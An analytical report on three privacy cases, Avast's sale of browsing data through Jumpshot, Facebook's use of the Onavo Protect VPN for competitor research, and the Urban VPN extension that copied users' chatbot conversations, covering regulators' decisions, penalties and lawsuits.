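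Two other contracts let buyers combine the histories with other data. LiveRamp, which helps businesses recognise the same person in different databases, had a worldwide licence for clicks, times and identifiers from May 2017 to April 2019. Under one agreement, it would match Jumpshot's identifiers to its own and pass data to other platforms for targeting advertisements. Lotame, which adds detail to companies' customer data, signed a contract in August 2018 that let it merge Jumpshot's records with its own and license the results. Jumpshot received a share of the revenue, so it earned more if Lotame found more uses for the data.

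Jumpshot never deleted any of the data it received from Avast, and by January 2020 it held more than eight petabytes of browsing information. Spread over 100 million devices, that is about 80 megabytes each, enough for hundreds of thousands of web addresses. In a sample of 100 entries, the FTC found visits to a paper on breast cancer symptoms, a financial aid application, directions between two places on Google Maps, and a French dating site whose address included a member's unique ID.

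### How a buyer could identify someone

Avast removed some identifying details before passing on the data. The Czech Office for Personal Data Protection's *Decision* (2024) describes Avast's method, which relied on a patented test of how common each part of a web address was. If many users had the same value in an address, the software treated it as harmless and kept it. A rare value might be a username or an order number, so the software could delete it or replace it with a word such as "private".

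This protects people from being identified by a single address, but not by a combination of ordinary addresses. Suppose 100 million people use the software, and a news article attracts one in 1,000 of them on a given day. Its address alone doesn't identify any of those 100,000 readers. But if someone opens three such articles on unrelated subjects, the expected number of other users who opened all three is 0.1. The Czech authority made the same point in legal terms when it attributed the uniqueness of the data to people's behaviour.

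A timestamp makes identification much easier. In 2022, the authority asked Avast whether its data could have shown, for example, that device abc123x added a particular iPad to an Amazon basket at 12:03:05 on 1 December 2019. Avast declined to answer. A shop that had bought a feed with that record could have identified the customer as follows:

1. The shop takes the product and time from the record and searches its own logs for a matching event.
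2. Suppose 50 customers a day add that iPad to their baskets, spread evenly over 24 hours. The chance that any of the other 49 did so in the same second is about 1 in 1,800. Even if the two companies' clocks disagree and the shop has to search a ten-second window, the chance is only about 1 in 180. The search will almost always find a single account, with a name and delivery address.
3. The shop attaches the name to abc123x.
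4. It then pulls every other record for abc123x, which shows what the customer did on other websites.

A login works just as well if the website knows when each member signed in. Rounding the times to the nearest hour would make the first match harder, since about two other customers would have added the same iPad in that hour. But a second purchase on another day would usually show which of the three was right.

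The authority saw little harm in a shop recognising its own sale, because the shop already knows who bought the iPad. The danger is that the shop also learns which sites the customer visited before and afterwards, and perhaps their religion, health or sexual orientation. Someone without customer records could also identify people. If the user of a device often looked up directions from one address in the morning and back to it in the evening, that address was probably their home.

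Some of Jumpshot's contracts, including the LiveRamp agreement, did not forbid re-identification. The FTC alleged that the others prohibited only linking the browsing history to details such as a home address. A buyer could still link the history to an advertising identifier, which may be all an advertiser needs to target the same person elsewhere. Jumpshot did not audit its buyers' compliance. Neither regulator identified a user whom a buyer had traced by name, so the evidence shows that re-identification was possible, but not how often it happened.

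Avast had reason to know that people could be identified from anonymized browsing data. The Czech Office for Personal Data Protection cites a study that matched browsing histories to social media profiles and identified 72% of 374 volunteers. Avast objected that the study used complete histories, while Jumpshot received only fragments. But Avast itself had warned, in a Twitter post it later deleted, that "it's very easy to identify you in an anonymized data set".

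### Disclosure without much scrutiny

Avast partly disclosed the sales in May 2015, when its chief technology officer described Jumpshot on the company's technical forum. According to the FTC, the post said that Jumpshot's customers received only aggregated results, from websites with at least 20 observed users. Aggregated results combine many people, as in "3,000 users visited this shop", but Jumpshot's feeds contained rows for individual users.

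In August 2018, while the Czech authority was inspecting other practices, Avast told it that data were going to Jumpshot and described them as anonymised. The authority had no evidence to the contrary and did not investigate further. A former employee later said in an interview that some of Avast's staff knew the data could be linked to people and raised this with the company, and that some left because of it.

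Users had even less information. In April 2019, Avast's installation screen said it might share information with third parties after removing anything that identified the user personally. The only button was "continue", and users who objected had to find a setting afterwards to opt out. In July 2019, Avast began asking for consent, with "No, thanks" as an option. The FTC reports that fewer than half of the users asked that year agreed, even though Avast told them that the data would be de-identified. If Avast had asked properly from the start, Jumpshot might therefore have lost more than half of its supply of data.

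Outsiders exposed the collection by examining the software. In October 2019, Wladimir Palant, the creator of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, reported that the extensions were sending Avast the web addresses people visited, along with a code identifying each user. Mozilla removed the extensions from its Firefox store in December. Google also banned them from the Chrome store, under a rule in force since April 2016 that allowed extensions to collect browsing activity only if a prominently described feature needed it. The rule was a form of purpose limitation that a private company could enforce by removing a product, but for more than three years it had not stopped the extensions.

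In January 2020, journalists traced the data to its buyers. TechRadar's *Avast hit with multimillion-euro fine for GDPR failure* credits PCMag and Motherboard with first revealing the sales. The FTC had also sent Avast a formal demand for information. On 30 January, Avast announced that it was closing Jumpshot.

### The Czech decision

The Czech authority fined Avast CZK 351 million (about $15 million; Dale, 2024) in March 2022 and rejected its appeal in April 2024. The authority found that Avast had no legal basis for sending personal data to Jumpshot and had not properly told users why it was doing so. The fine covers at least two full months between April and July 2019, a much shorter period than the sales lasted.

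Avast's main defence was that the GDPR did not apply because the data were anonymous. It said it had removed direct identifiers and any details that might lead to those identifiers, and that its contract barred Jumpshot from reversing the process. It also argued that the same data can be personal for a company that can identify people and anonymous for one that can't. Otherwise, it said, almost any information derived from people would remain personal data forever, because someone might have the additional information needed to identify them.

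That is a serious argument, and the Czech Office for Personal Data Protection acknowledged that a recent EU court ruling had moved towards it. But the authority did not think it would help Avast, because Jumpshot could identify people from public sources and its customers had their own databases. The authority also gave much less weight to a contractual ban than to a legal one. The parties can change a contract, and the people whose data it covers usually can't see or enforce it.

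Avast also had to prove that the data were anonymous, because the GDPR requires companies to show that they comply. The authority asked for a sample of the data before and after identifiers were removed, but Avast refused, citing its right not to incriminate itself. An attachment to the contract was supposed to list what Jumpshot would receive, but it was blank, and Avast said the companies had never finished it. A clause in the contract acknowledged that the data might include personal data. Without a sample, the authority relied mainly on what it called circumstantial evidence, including the contract and Jumpshot's advertising. Its finding is more convincing because the FTC, which had access to Jumpshot's contracts with its customers, reached a similar conclusion.

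Avast's second defence was that even if the data were personal, Jumpshot used them for statistics, which the GDPR generally treats as compatible with the original purpose. The authority replied that statistical work produces results about groups. Avast's contract allowed Jumpshot to use the data "in whole" and give customers access to them, and Jumpshot's website offered a "super-detailed view of every buyer path". Avast dismissed the website's wording as simplified marketing. The authority doubted that false advertising would have fooled large multinational customers. It accepted that users might expect an antivirus company to compile statistics to improve its antivirus software, but not to sell their data for someone else's business.

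Avast's third defence was legitimate interest, a legal basis that allows some processing without consent if the company's interests outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Avast cited its commercial interests and product improvement, and said the risk to users was minimal because they could opt out. The authority found that Avast had never properly weighed its interests against the effect on users, because it had assumed the data were anonymous. It also thought a proper assessment would have gone against Avast, because people who install security software to keep their data private had little reason to expect a sale, and an opt-out based on misleading information did not give them a real choice.

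Avast called the breach purely formal because nobody had shown that it harmed any user. The authority answered that data protection law is meant to prevent harm, so creating a risk of harm was enough. This seems right, because victims of this trade would rarely find out who had identified them, but it also means that the fine does not measure the damage.

In September 2025, the Municipal Court in Prague (Městský soud v Praze, 2025) upheld both findings of guilt but annulled the confirmation of the fine. It also struck out the authority's statement that the transfers concerned about 100 million users. According to the full judgment, Městský soud v Praze's *Rozsudek*, the authority had taken that figure from Jumpshot's advertising while accepting Avast's claim that Jumpshot had other sources of data. If Jumpshot did have other sources, Avast must have supplied data on fewer than 100 million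 users. Avast's own analysis put the number at about 54.6 million.

At the hearing, the authority's lawyer argued that a count of 54 million users was too low to be credible, because dividing Jumpshot's eight petabytes among them would give each about 20,000 web addresses a month. The court would not consider this calculation because it was not in the authority's decision. The court sent the user count and the penalty back to the authority and left open whether the fine should change.

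### The FTC order and the refunds

The FTC announced its complaint and a proposed settlement in February 2024 and finalised the order that June. Avast had to pay $16.5 million and delete the data it had sent to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms derived from that data, so it could not keep a model trained on the browsing histories. It may no longer sell or license browsing data from its own products for advertising, and it needs users' express consent to do so with data from other companies' products.

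The FTC charged Avast with unfairness as well as deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A company can often avoid a deception charge by disclosing a sale somewhere in its privacy policy, but under the unfairness charge the FTC could also object to the sale itself and to keeping detailed browsing histories indefinitely.

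Even so, the order has gaps. It bans sales for advertising, but some of Jumpshot's customers were investment companies. A sale to an investor might fall outside the ban, although Avast would still be barred from misrepresenting it. Avast must also tell Jumpshot's former customers to delete the data and any models built from them, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*. But the buyers were not parties to the settlement, and some may have passed the data on. Outside assessors will review Avast's privacy programme every two years for 20 years, which does more to prevent similar sales than to recover the data already sold.

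Only people who had paid for the software could claim the money, though Avast had also sold the data of people who used only the free version. The FTC emailed 3,690,813 paying customers, and in December 2025 it announced that it was sending nearly $15.3 million to the 103,152 who had filed valid claims. These claimants were about 3% of those contacted and received an average of $148 each. If everyone contacted had claimed an equal share, each would have received about $4, so the payments are a poor measure of what a browsing history is worth or how much harm its sale caused.

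### What the data were worth to Avast

In 2019, the British information company Ascential paid $60.8 million for 35% of Jumpshot. That price implies a value of about $174 million for the whole company, or roughly $1.70 for each of the 100 million people in its advertised panel. Jumpshot had lost $4.6 million in 2018, so Ascential was presumably paying for expected growth. The loss also shows that preparing and selling the data cost money, even though Avast already had them.

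The American payment and the original Czech fine total about $31.5 million, or roughly 30 cents per panel member. If Avast's count of 54.6 million is correct and Jumpshot's other sources added little, the value per user rises to about $3.20 and the penalties per user to 58 cents. Either way, the penalties are about 18% of the value that Ascential's investment implied.

The comparison is only a rough guide to deterrence. The FTC's case covered collection, retention and sales over about six years, while the Czech fine was for at least two months of transfers and for informing users poorly, and its final amount is unsettled. The $174 million was an estimate of future profits, most of which Jumpshot never had time to earn. According to the FTC, Jumpshot's gross revenue over the whole period was in the tens of millions of dollars, so the penalties may have taken a large part of it. Closing Jumpshot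 cost Avast more on paper, since Avast's remaining 65% was worth about $113 million at Ascential's price, but most of that loss was a gain Avast would not have had without selling the data.

Avast's shares on the Prague exchange fell significantly long before either penalty, and even before the Czech authority announced that it would look into the case. The authority attributed the fall to press reports. Avast was worth several billion dollars, so a 1% fall would have cost its shareholders about as much as both penalties combined. Some of the shareholders' loss may have reflected the fines and lost revenue that investors expected, so it can't simply be added to those amounts. Still, Avast's reputation was probably worth far more to it than the browsing data.

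That reputation had not prevented the sales while few people knew about them. Subscriptions had not prevented them either, since Avast also sold the browsing data of customers who had paid for premium versions, which it said would remove third-party advertising. A manager deciding in 2014 whether to start selling would also have discounted any penalty by the chance of getting caught. If that chance had seemed like one in five, a penalty of 30 cents per user would have counted as only 6 cents.

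## Onavo Protect: a privacy app used for market research

Onavo Protect was a free VPN app that Facebook, now called Meta, owned from 2013 until it closed the service in 2019. Facebook promoted the app as a way to keep personal data safe and used records of the app's users' activity to study rival apps. Facebook could use this data itself, whereas Avast needed outside buyers to make money from its users' browsing histories.

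### What a VPN operator can see

When a phone uses a café's Wi-Fi, everything it sends passes through the café's router. Most apps encrypt their content, so the café can't read a message, but it can see which server the phone is contacting. A VPN hides this too. The VPN app encrypts each packet, including its final address, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the VPN operator. The café sees only traffic to the operator's server. That server removes the outer layer, reads the final address and forwards the original packet. Replies return by the same route.

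The operator has to read the final address to deliver the packet. It can usually learn the destination server's name too, because phones normally send that name in readable form while setting up an encrypted connection. Suppose a phone contacts Snapchat's servers 12 times in a day, mostly in the evening, and exchanges 80 megabytes with them. The operator can't read the messages or see the pictures, but it can tell when and how heavily the phone's owner uses Snapchat. With the same records from many phones, it can estimate whether Snapchat is gaining users.

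A VPN needs each address only long enough to forward the packet. The operator may want traffic totals to plan capacity or stop abuse, but doesn't need a lasting record of which apps each person used.

Onavo Protect also collected information from the phone itself, including which apps were on it, how often people opened them and how long they spent in each. The Android version had some reason to read this, since it let users track and limit the mobile data each app used, but a phone can do that without sending the records to anyone.

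### Facebook buys its supplier

Onavo began as a data compression and VPN company and later provided statistics about app use, according to BuzzFeed News. Facebook was already using Onavo's data to track the messaging service WhatsApp when it bought Onavo for $100 million in October 2013. Within days, Onavo told its other business customers that they would lose access in six days, according to the FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2021), part of an antitrust case against Facebook.

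The purchase therefore reduced the number of companies that could use the data. Judged only by third-party access, Onavo became less like surveillance infrastructure after Facebook bought it. Onavo was already in the market research business before the sale, but now the data belonged to a company that competed with many of the apps the data covered. In December 2013, a Facebook employee wrote in a slide deck, "We should use that to also help us make strategic acquisitions."

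Apple removed Onavo Protect from its App Store in August 2018 under developer terms that restricted the collection of information about other apps on a phone for analytics. According to a report quoted by Gruber (2024), the news site TechCrunch revealed in 2019 that Facebook had been secretly paying teenagers for access to their web activity through Onavo. Lander & Rogers' *Case study* notes that Facebook withdrew the app from Google's store in February 2019, and the service ended in May.

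### The Australian judgment

In December 2020, Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Facebook and two of its subsidiaries, Facebook Israel and Onavo Inc. Shortly before trial, the subsidiaries admitted that their app store listings were likely to mislead the public. In July 2023, Justice Abraham approved an agreed penalty of A$10 million for each subsidiary (*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc*, 2023).

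The case concerned listings from February 2016 to October 2017. On Google's store, Onavo invited people to "use a free, fast and secure VPN to protect personal information". On Apple's, it offered "Peace of Mind When You Browse" and help securing bank account and credit card details. The Apple listing did disclose that Onavo "receives and analyzes information about your mobile data and app use", but presented this as part of the protection, so a reader would probably have understood it as a security check.

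The data from Onavo Protect included exact web addresses, location information and actions people took inside apps. Facebook used statistics from this data for advertising and marketing, product improvement and commercial strategy. In internal documents, staff called the app "a business intelligence tool" and described its users as a sample about whom they could know "nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device".

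Users could not easily find out about these other uses. Onavo showed a link to its terms of service after they had downloaded the app and opened it for the first time. The terms ran to 12 pages without a summary and did not disclose that Facebook would receive the data. That disclosure was in a 10-page privacy policy, which users had to open through another link. For four months, iPhone users also saw some text alongside the links.

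The breach was narrow. The subsidiaries had failed to disclose the other uses prominently enough in or near the listings, but the court did not hold that using VPN data for market research was unlawful in itself. A plain sentence in each listing might have prevented the penalty. The court dismissed the case against Meta because the parties agreed that Meta had used the statistics but had taken no part in the misleading promotion.

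Australians installed the app 271,220 times in the period, so the A$20 million penalty comes to about A$74 per install, or more per person if some people installed it more than once. Avast's penalties came to between 30 and 58 US cents per user, but they were spread over users in many countries rather than one. The Australian penalty went to the Australian government, and the subsidiaries also paid A$400,000 towards the regulator's costs.

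The theoretical maximum penalty was more than A$145 billion, because the law allowed up to A$1.1 million each time a consumer read a misleading listing. Abraham considered that figure too large to be useful and, taking Meta's resources into account, accepted A$20 million as enough to deter similar conduct. It seems doubtful that this amount would deter a parent company of Meta's size. By the FTC's figures, Facebook made more than $29 billion in profit in 2020, a rate at which it would earn the penalty, about US$13.5 million at the time, in roughly four hours.

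### Meta's reply

Meta's defence is stronger than the penalty might suggest. In the statement AdNews printed, it pointed out that Onavo Protect was a working free VPN and that the ACCC had never alleged otherwise. People on public Wi-Fi got protection from eavesdroppers. Onavo disclosed the other uses in its terms of service and privacy policy, and Meta said all user data were anonymised and aggregated before it used them. The regulator accepted that the listings were not deliberately misleading. Abraham found no evidence that senior managers at either subsidiary were involved in the breach, and noted that users of the free app had suffered no financial loss.

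Meta could add that measuring audiences with panels is an old and respectable business. Television ratings companies do it, and few people would say these companies wrong a household by using its viewing data to help show that a programme is losing popularity.

But those households know they are on a panel. Abraham accepted the ACCC's argument that people interested in downloading Onavo Protect were concerned about their privacy, so the undisclosed use mattered to the people the app attracted. Even if whoever wrote the listings acted in good faith, the listings didn't tell those people about that use before they installed the app.

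The point about anonymised data is stronger. Unlike Jumpshot's customers, Facebook's analysts worked with statistics about groups, which are much less likely to expose an individual. But the companies started from individual records. Abraham found that Meta could use an algorithm to combine a person's Onavo data with their Facebook account information. It could hardly have done this with group totals alone, so the protection depended on how the companies handled the individual records before aggregating them.

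Aggregating the data also did little to reduce its value to Facebook, because market research needs only totals. Suppose a panel has 200,000 phones and 2,000 of them, or 1%, use a rival app. If the app grows by 10% in a month, that number rises to about 2,200. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 130 between two random samples, so an analyst could be fairly confident that the growth was real. If half of the panel left, the count would go from 1,000 to 1,100 and chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 90, so the growth would still be visible, though less clearly. VPN users aren't typical phone owners, but this matters less for spotting growth than for measuring an app's total audience.

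A person who objected to helping Facebook watch its rivals could stop using Onavo Protect, but Facebook would learn almost as much without them. The people most affected by what it learned might be a rival's owners and users, who had never installed the app.

### Which decisions the data informed

The companies' admissions in Australia establish that the statistics informed Facebook's commercial strategy in general, and there is good evidence that Facebook also used Onavo to track WhatsApp. In December 2018, a UK parliamentary committee published internal charts that Facebook had tried to keep confidential. BuzzFeed News reported that one showed WhatsApp handling 8.2 billion messages a day, compared with 3.5 billion for Facebook Messenger on mobile phones. Onavo data from April 2013 also showed WhatsApp well ahead of Messenger in some respects.

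Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion in February 2014. According to CircleID (2018), the committee's chairman, Damian Collins, concluded that Onavo's data had helped Facebook decide which companies to acquire. The FTC went further and alleged that Facebook had used the data to identify WhatsApp as a target.

That allegation fits poorly with the dates. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) cites evidence that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was willing to pay $1 billion for WhatsApp by April 2012, a year before the Onavo figures and 18 months before Facebook bought Onavo. The court also describes fears that Google would buy WhatsApp, and renewed interest from Google shortly before the final offer. Facebook evidently didn't need Onavo's data to notice WhatsApp, though the data may well have made the purchase seem more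 urgent or supported a higher price.

The evidence for other decisions is more indirect. According to the FTC, Facebook reportedly found tbh, a polling app popular with teenagers, through Onavo. It bought tbh in 2017 and later closed it. The NZ Herald, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Facebook saw in Onavo's data in 2016 that Snapchat's growth had slowed, before Snapchat's owner disclosed it. MLex's *Facebook's Onavo could be key to monopolization case against the company* links the data to Facebook's adoption of features from Snapchat, Timehop and Houseparty. The public evidence doesn't show what Facebook would have done without Onavo in any of these cases.

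The FTC's antitrust case did not settle whether Facebook had bought WhatsApp to remove a competitor, or how far Onavo's data had influenced the purchase. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had failed to prove that Meta currently held a monopoly in personal social networking, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Because he decided the case on the boundaries of that market, he set WhatsApp aside, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), and did not need to answer either question.

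A separate lawsuit concerns how Facebook sought data that operating a VPN did not give it. In a 2016 email quoted by Quartz, Zuckerberg complained that "we have no analytics about them" because Snapchat encrypted its traffic, and he asked executives to find a way to get some. In *Klein v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), Brian Dunne and other lawyers for advertisers suing Meta allege that Onavo's team then built a programme to read encrypted usage data from Snapchat, and later from YouTube and Amazon. They say the programme used the phones of paid research participants, so the allegation does not show that Facebook decrypted the traffic of ordinary Onavo Protect users.

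Facebook's staff disagreed about whether the project was a good idea, according to the report Gruber quotes. In September 2025, the judge dismissed related claims by Facebook users, but the advertisers' case was still pending when PYMNTS reported the ruling. If the allegation is true, encryption limited what Facebook could learn as a VPN operator and gave the company a reason to seek deeper access.

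### Why a ban on selling data would not have helped

When the UK committee released the documents, Facebook replied, "We've never sold people's data", Fortune (2018) reported. Nothing known about Onavo Protect under Facebook's ownership contradicts this. A law against selling user data would have applied to Onavo's earlier business of supplying statistics only if it also covered aggregated data. It would not have stopped Facebook from using Onavo's data after buying the company. Similarly, the FTC's order against Avast barely addresses a parent company that studies its competitors.

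A parent company may also value the data more than any outside buyer would. If better information had lowered the price of WhatsApp by 1%, Facebook would have saved $190 million, almost twice what it paid for Onavo. A company that only ran a VPN would not have been making such a purchase. Support from another part of the business is therefore a weak safeguard if that part has its own uses for the data.

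Purpose limitation looks like a better remedy because it covers uses inside a company as well as sales. But Facebook's group totals would have been more likely to qualify for the European exception for statistics than Jumpshot's device records, even though the research served a business unrelated to protecting VPN users.

Internal reuse is also hard to detect from outside. A VPN is designed to send all of a phone's traffic to its operator, so the kind of test that exposed Avast's extensions can't show whether the operator keeps a record for its parent company. Researchers could still notice an app sending extra information about what else was on the phone, which is the kind of collection Apple's rule covered. The rule applied whether or not Facebook sold the data, but Apple enforced it almost five years after Facebook bought Onavo.

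## Urban VPN: a safety feature that copied chatbot conversations

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension that hides its users' network addresses from the websites they visit. After an automatic update in July 2025, it began copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots and sending them to its publisher, Urban Cyber Security. The company was also advertising a feature of the extension that warned people before they gave personal details to a chatbot.

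### What an extension can read

Onavo could see which services a phone contacted, but encryption usually hid the content. An extension runs inside the browser, which decrypts each page. If the extension has permission to run on every website, it can read the text on the page, anything the user types, and the data the page exchanges with its server. An ad blocker needs this kind of broad access because ads can appear anywhere. A VPN doesn't need to read pages to route traffic, but many VPN extensions also block ads or check links.

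Browsers update extensions automatically, usually without telling the user. This is mostly good for security, because a publisher can fix a dangerous flaw within hours. If a new version asks for much broader permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. But an extension that can already read every page doesn't need a new permission to start copying some of them. The 4 million people who were using Urban VPN Proxy in Chrome by April 2025, according to its Chrome Web Store listing, had agreed to install a version that did not copy chats.

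### What Koi found

The security company Koi published an analysis of the extension's code in December 2025. Koi found no code for collecting chatbot conversations in versions before 5.5.0, which Urban VPN released on 9 July 2025. From that version on, the extension contained a separate script for each of eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI.

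When a user opened ChatGPT, the extension inserted the matching script into the page. The script replaced the two standard browser functions that web pages use to communicate with their servers, so all the page's traffic passed through the extension's code. If the user asked about a medicine, for example, the script copied the question as it was sent and the answer before it appeared on the screen. It added the time, the conversation's ID and the name of the AI model, then passed everything to the extension's background process, which compressed the data and sent it to Urban VPN's servers.

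The copying continued when the VPN was disconnected and when the user had turned off the chatbot warnings. The only way to stop it was to disable or remove the extension. This is the strongest evidence that the copying had a purpose other than providing the warnings, because it continued for users who no longer received them.

The extension could have shown its warnings without collecting this much data. Email addresses and phone numbers have recognisable formats, so an extension can find them in a prompt without sending the prompt anywhere. To check the links in a chatbot's reply, it would have to send the company at most the links themselves.

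Koi found the same code in three related products: 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. The Chrome and Edge versions of the four products had about 8.03 million installations, 91% of them of Urban VPN Proxy. The number of people whose chats Urban VPN took is unknown, according to the Russian news report *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (Antipov, 2026). The installation total doesn't measure it, because some people installed an extension in two browsers, others never used a chatbot, and the total leaves out anyone who removed an extension between July and December.

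Koi sells software that monitors extensions, and its analysis ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025), which repeated Koi's findings, ends with an advertisement for Malwarebytes' own VPN. These commercial interests are a reason to be wary of the more dramatic claims. They matter less for claims about the code, which other researchers could download and inspect. Urban VPN's privacy policy also allowed it to collect prompts and replies.

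### What Urban VPN told its users

Someone installing the extension in late 2025 could have seen four descriptions of it.

| Text | What a user could learn from it | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Store listing | The extension checks prompts for personal data and replies for unsafe links. The developer does not sell data "outside of the approved use cases". | It does not mention that the company keeps conversations or uses them for marketing. |
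| Consent prompt | The extension processes "ChatAI communication" to provide protection. | The copying continued with the protection turned off. |
| Privacy policy | The company collects prompts and replies, and discloses prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". | The listing and the consent prompt gave only protective reasons for reading chats. |
| "Featured" badge | Google has reviewed the extension and found that it meets a high standard. | The extension already had the badge in April 2025, before the copying began. |

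The clearest conflict is over what the data was used for. Tom's Guide's *This VPN is harvesting your AI conversations* pointed out that Urban VPN also declared in its store listing that it did not use data for purposes unrelated to the extension's main function. Marketing analytics is unrelated to running a VPN or warning people about phone numbers in their prompts.

The statement about sales is harder to prove false, because it made an exception for approved uses and the company might not regard an affiliate as a third party. But Urban VPN's website also has a "Do not sell" page for users who want it to "stop selling your data anonymously to 3rd parties", according to Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol*. Urban VPN says in its *Privacy policy for Urban Shield*, which covers a related Firefox extension, that it does not sell personal data. These statements could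 all be consistent if the company thinks data stop being personal once it removes the identifying details. Avast made a similar argument, and the Czech authority rejected it.

In April 2025, the company's Chrome Web Store listing for *Urban Browser Guard* already carried a plainer notice, which said that the company shared aggregated browsing data with affiliates and business partners "for commercial use". A similar sentence in the Urban VPN Proxy listing about chatbot conversations would have told people much more than the description of the warnings did.

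The order of events further weakened users' consent. Antipov reports that Urban VPN updated its privacy policy on 25 June 2025, two weeks before it released the new code, so it disclosed the collection in advance, but only to people who reread the policy. According to Koi, users who had installed the extension before July never saw the new consent prompt. The company also reserves the right, in the Urban Shield policy, to change its terms at any time, so even a careful reader can't know what they will have agreed to a year later.

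### Where the conversations went

Koi traced the conversations as far as Urban VPN's servers and relied on the company's privacy policy for what happened next. In the policy, Urban VPN said it shared raw browsing data, which it defined as including prompts and replies, with its affiliate BiScience. BiScience would use the data to produce commercial "insights" and share those with business partners.

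Koi called BiScience a data broker and wrote that the conversations were "sold to advertisers" from Urban VPN's servers. Koi did not observe a sale or see conversations arrive at BiScience, so this claim goes further than its evidence. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* more cautiously described the extensions as "potentially" selling the conversations.

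BiScience was already in the browsing data business. Koi cites earlier work by the security researcher John Tuckner, who found that BiScience collected browsing histories from millions of people and linked them to persistent device identifiers. BiScience also supplied other extension developers with code for collecting and selling their users' data. Jain (2025), in *Urban VPN AI Chat Data Collection Raises Security Concerns*, writes that Wladimir Palant, the researcher who exposed Avast's extensions, had also investigated BiScience.

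This looks like incentive drift. As people began to tell chatbots about their health, work and money, an extension that could already read web pages gained access to a new and valuable kind of data. With Urban VPN's users and BiScience's customers already in place, the companies mainly needed a script for each chatbot.

Conversations are also harder to anonymise than web addresses. Avast's software could delete a rare value, such as an order number, from an address. But suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I run the only bakery in my village, and my doctor has found a lump." The message contains no name or phone number, yet a neighbour could identify the writer if an earlier message named the village. A filter that removed every unusual detail would also remove much of what makes the conversation useful to a marketer.

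According to TechRadar's *This Google Chrome extension has been silently stealing every AI prompt*, Urban VPN's policy describes filtering and de-identifying prompts but does not guarantee the result. Even a good filter would miss many prompts at this scale. If a million users each sent ten prompts a day, 2% of the prompts contained identifying details, and the filter caught 95% of those, it would still miss 10,000 prompts a day.

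Urban VPN now also offers privacy as a paid extra. Gray (2026), in *Urban VPN Review*, found that the install terms make a promise of no data collection a feature of the Premium plan, which costs $59.40 for a year and also includes faster connection methods and other features. On Android, free users get 100 megabytes a day unless they turn on a feature called Safe Browsing, which sends Urban VPN the addresses they visit, a persistent device ID, their approximate location and the app they are using. Gray's review recommends rival VPNs, but these terms are unusually explicit about what free users give in return.

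### The company's reply

Urban VPN did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's questions before the magazine published *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*. Antipov reports that the company later replied on its blog, denying that it had collected conversations covertly.

The company's own documents partly support that denial. The consent prompt mentioned chatbot communication and referred users to the privacy policy, which disclosed the collection and the marketing use. The policy also says that the company shares browsing data with BiScience on the basis of consent, which users can withdraw. Someone who installed the extension in August 2025 and clicked through the prompt had a chance to learn about these practices.

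That defence doesn't cover people who had installed the extension earlier and never saw the prompt. The prompt also gave new users a protective reason that the technical findings contradict. Users seem to have had no practical way to withdraw consent other than removing or disabling the extension.

The filtering is harder to assess because outsiders can't check how well it worked. Koi describes complete conversations leaving the browser, so any filter that removed sensitive details probably ran on the company's servers. It might have kept some names from BiScience, but Urban VPN would still have received the full text.

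### The lawsuit

On 25 November 2026, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that lawyers were investigating whether three of the company's extensions had captured and shared Californians' chats without consent. A California resident then sued. According to Antipov, the federal court for the Northern District of California registered the case, *Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security Inc. et al* (No. 5:26-cv-15246), on 3 December 2026.

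The plaintiff alleges that the defendants secretly intercepted conversations in real time, even when the VPN was not connected, and profited from them. The suit is a proposed class action, so a judge would have to approve the class before the plaintiff could represent other users. The case is days old, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Koi's analysis is good evidence that the extension copied chats, and in its privacy policy, the company claimed a right to use them commercially. As Antipov notes, nobody has publicly established how much data other companies received or on what terms.

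The timing of the copying could matter because American wiretapping law generally treats intercepting a message in transit differently from reading a stored copy. Consent is likely to matter too. If the claims rely on California's wiretapping law, which usually requires every party to consent, users' clicks on a prompt may not be enough to protect Urban VPN, because the companies running the chatbots were also parties to the conversations.

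### What Google and Microsoft did

On 17 December 2025, two days after Koi published its analysis, Jain found the extension still available in both Google's and Microsoft's stores. Malwarebytes reported that by that night the publisher's extensions appeared to be gone from Google's store, but the ones Koi had identified were still available in Microsoft's.

Urban VPN later returned to the Chrome Web Store, which carried a version dated 12 January 2026. By the version of 12 February, the company had dropped "AI protection" from the listing, but it still declared that it did not sell data outside approved uses. Tom's Guide found that spring that the company's privacy policy still covered prompts and replies. The policy leaves the company free to copy them, but it does not show that the current extension does so. In November 2026, Gray put the number of users at 7 million, a million more than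 when Koi exposed the extension.

The new listing describes protection against phishing and malicious advertisements as optional. Gray found that the extension turned these filters on at the first connection. With them on, it processes the addresses users visit and the advertisements they click.

The safe-browsing extension Web of Trust had a similar history. It rated how trustworthy websites were, and it received the addresses users visited in order to show them the ratings. In November 2016, reporters at the German broadcaster NDR revealed that its operator had passed browsing data to other companies, and they identified individual users in a sample they had obtained. The operator's privacy policy had disclosed the collection but described the data as anonymous. The extension disappeared from the Firefox and Chrome stores and later returned with changed privacy controls.

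Store review could have caught Urban VPN's copying, since the scripts that intercepted chats were in the code that users downloaded. Google's rules also banned developers from transferring user data to data brokers. Koi took the badge to mean that a Google reviewer had either missed the copying or accepted it. But the extension had the badge by April 2025, so the review behind it may have covered an earlier, harmless version. Google's failure was to leave the badge in place for five months after the code changed.

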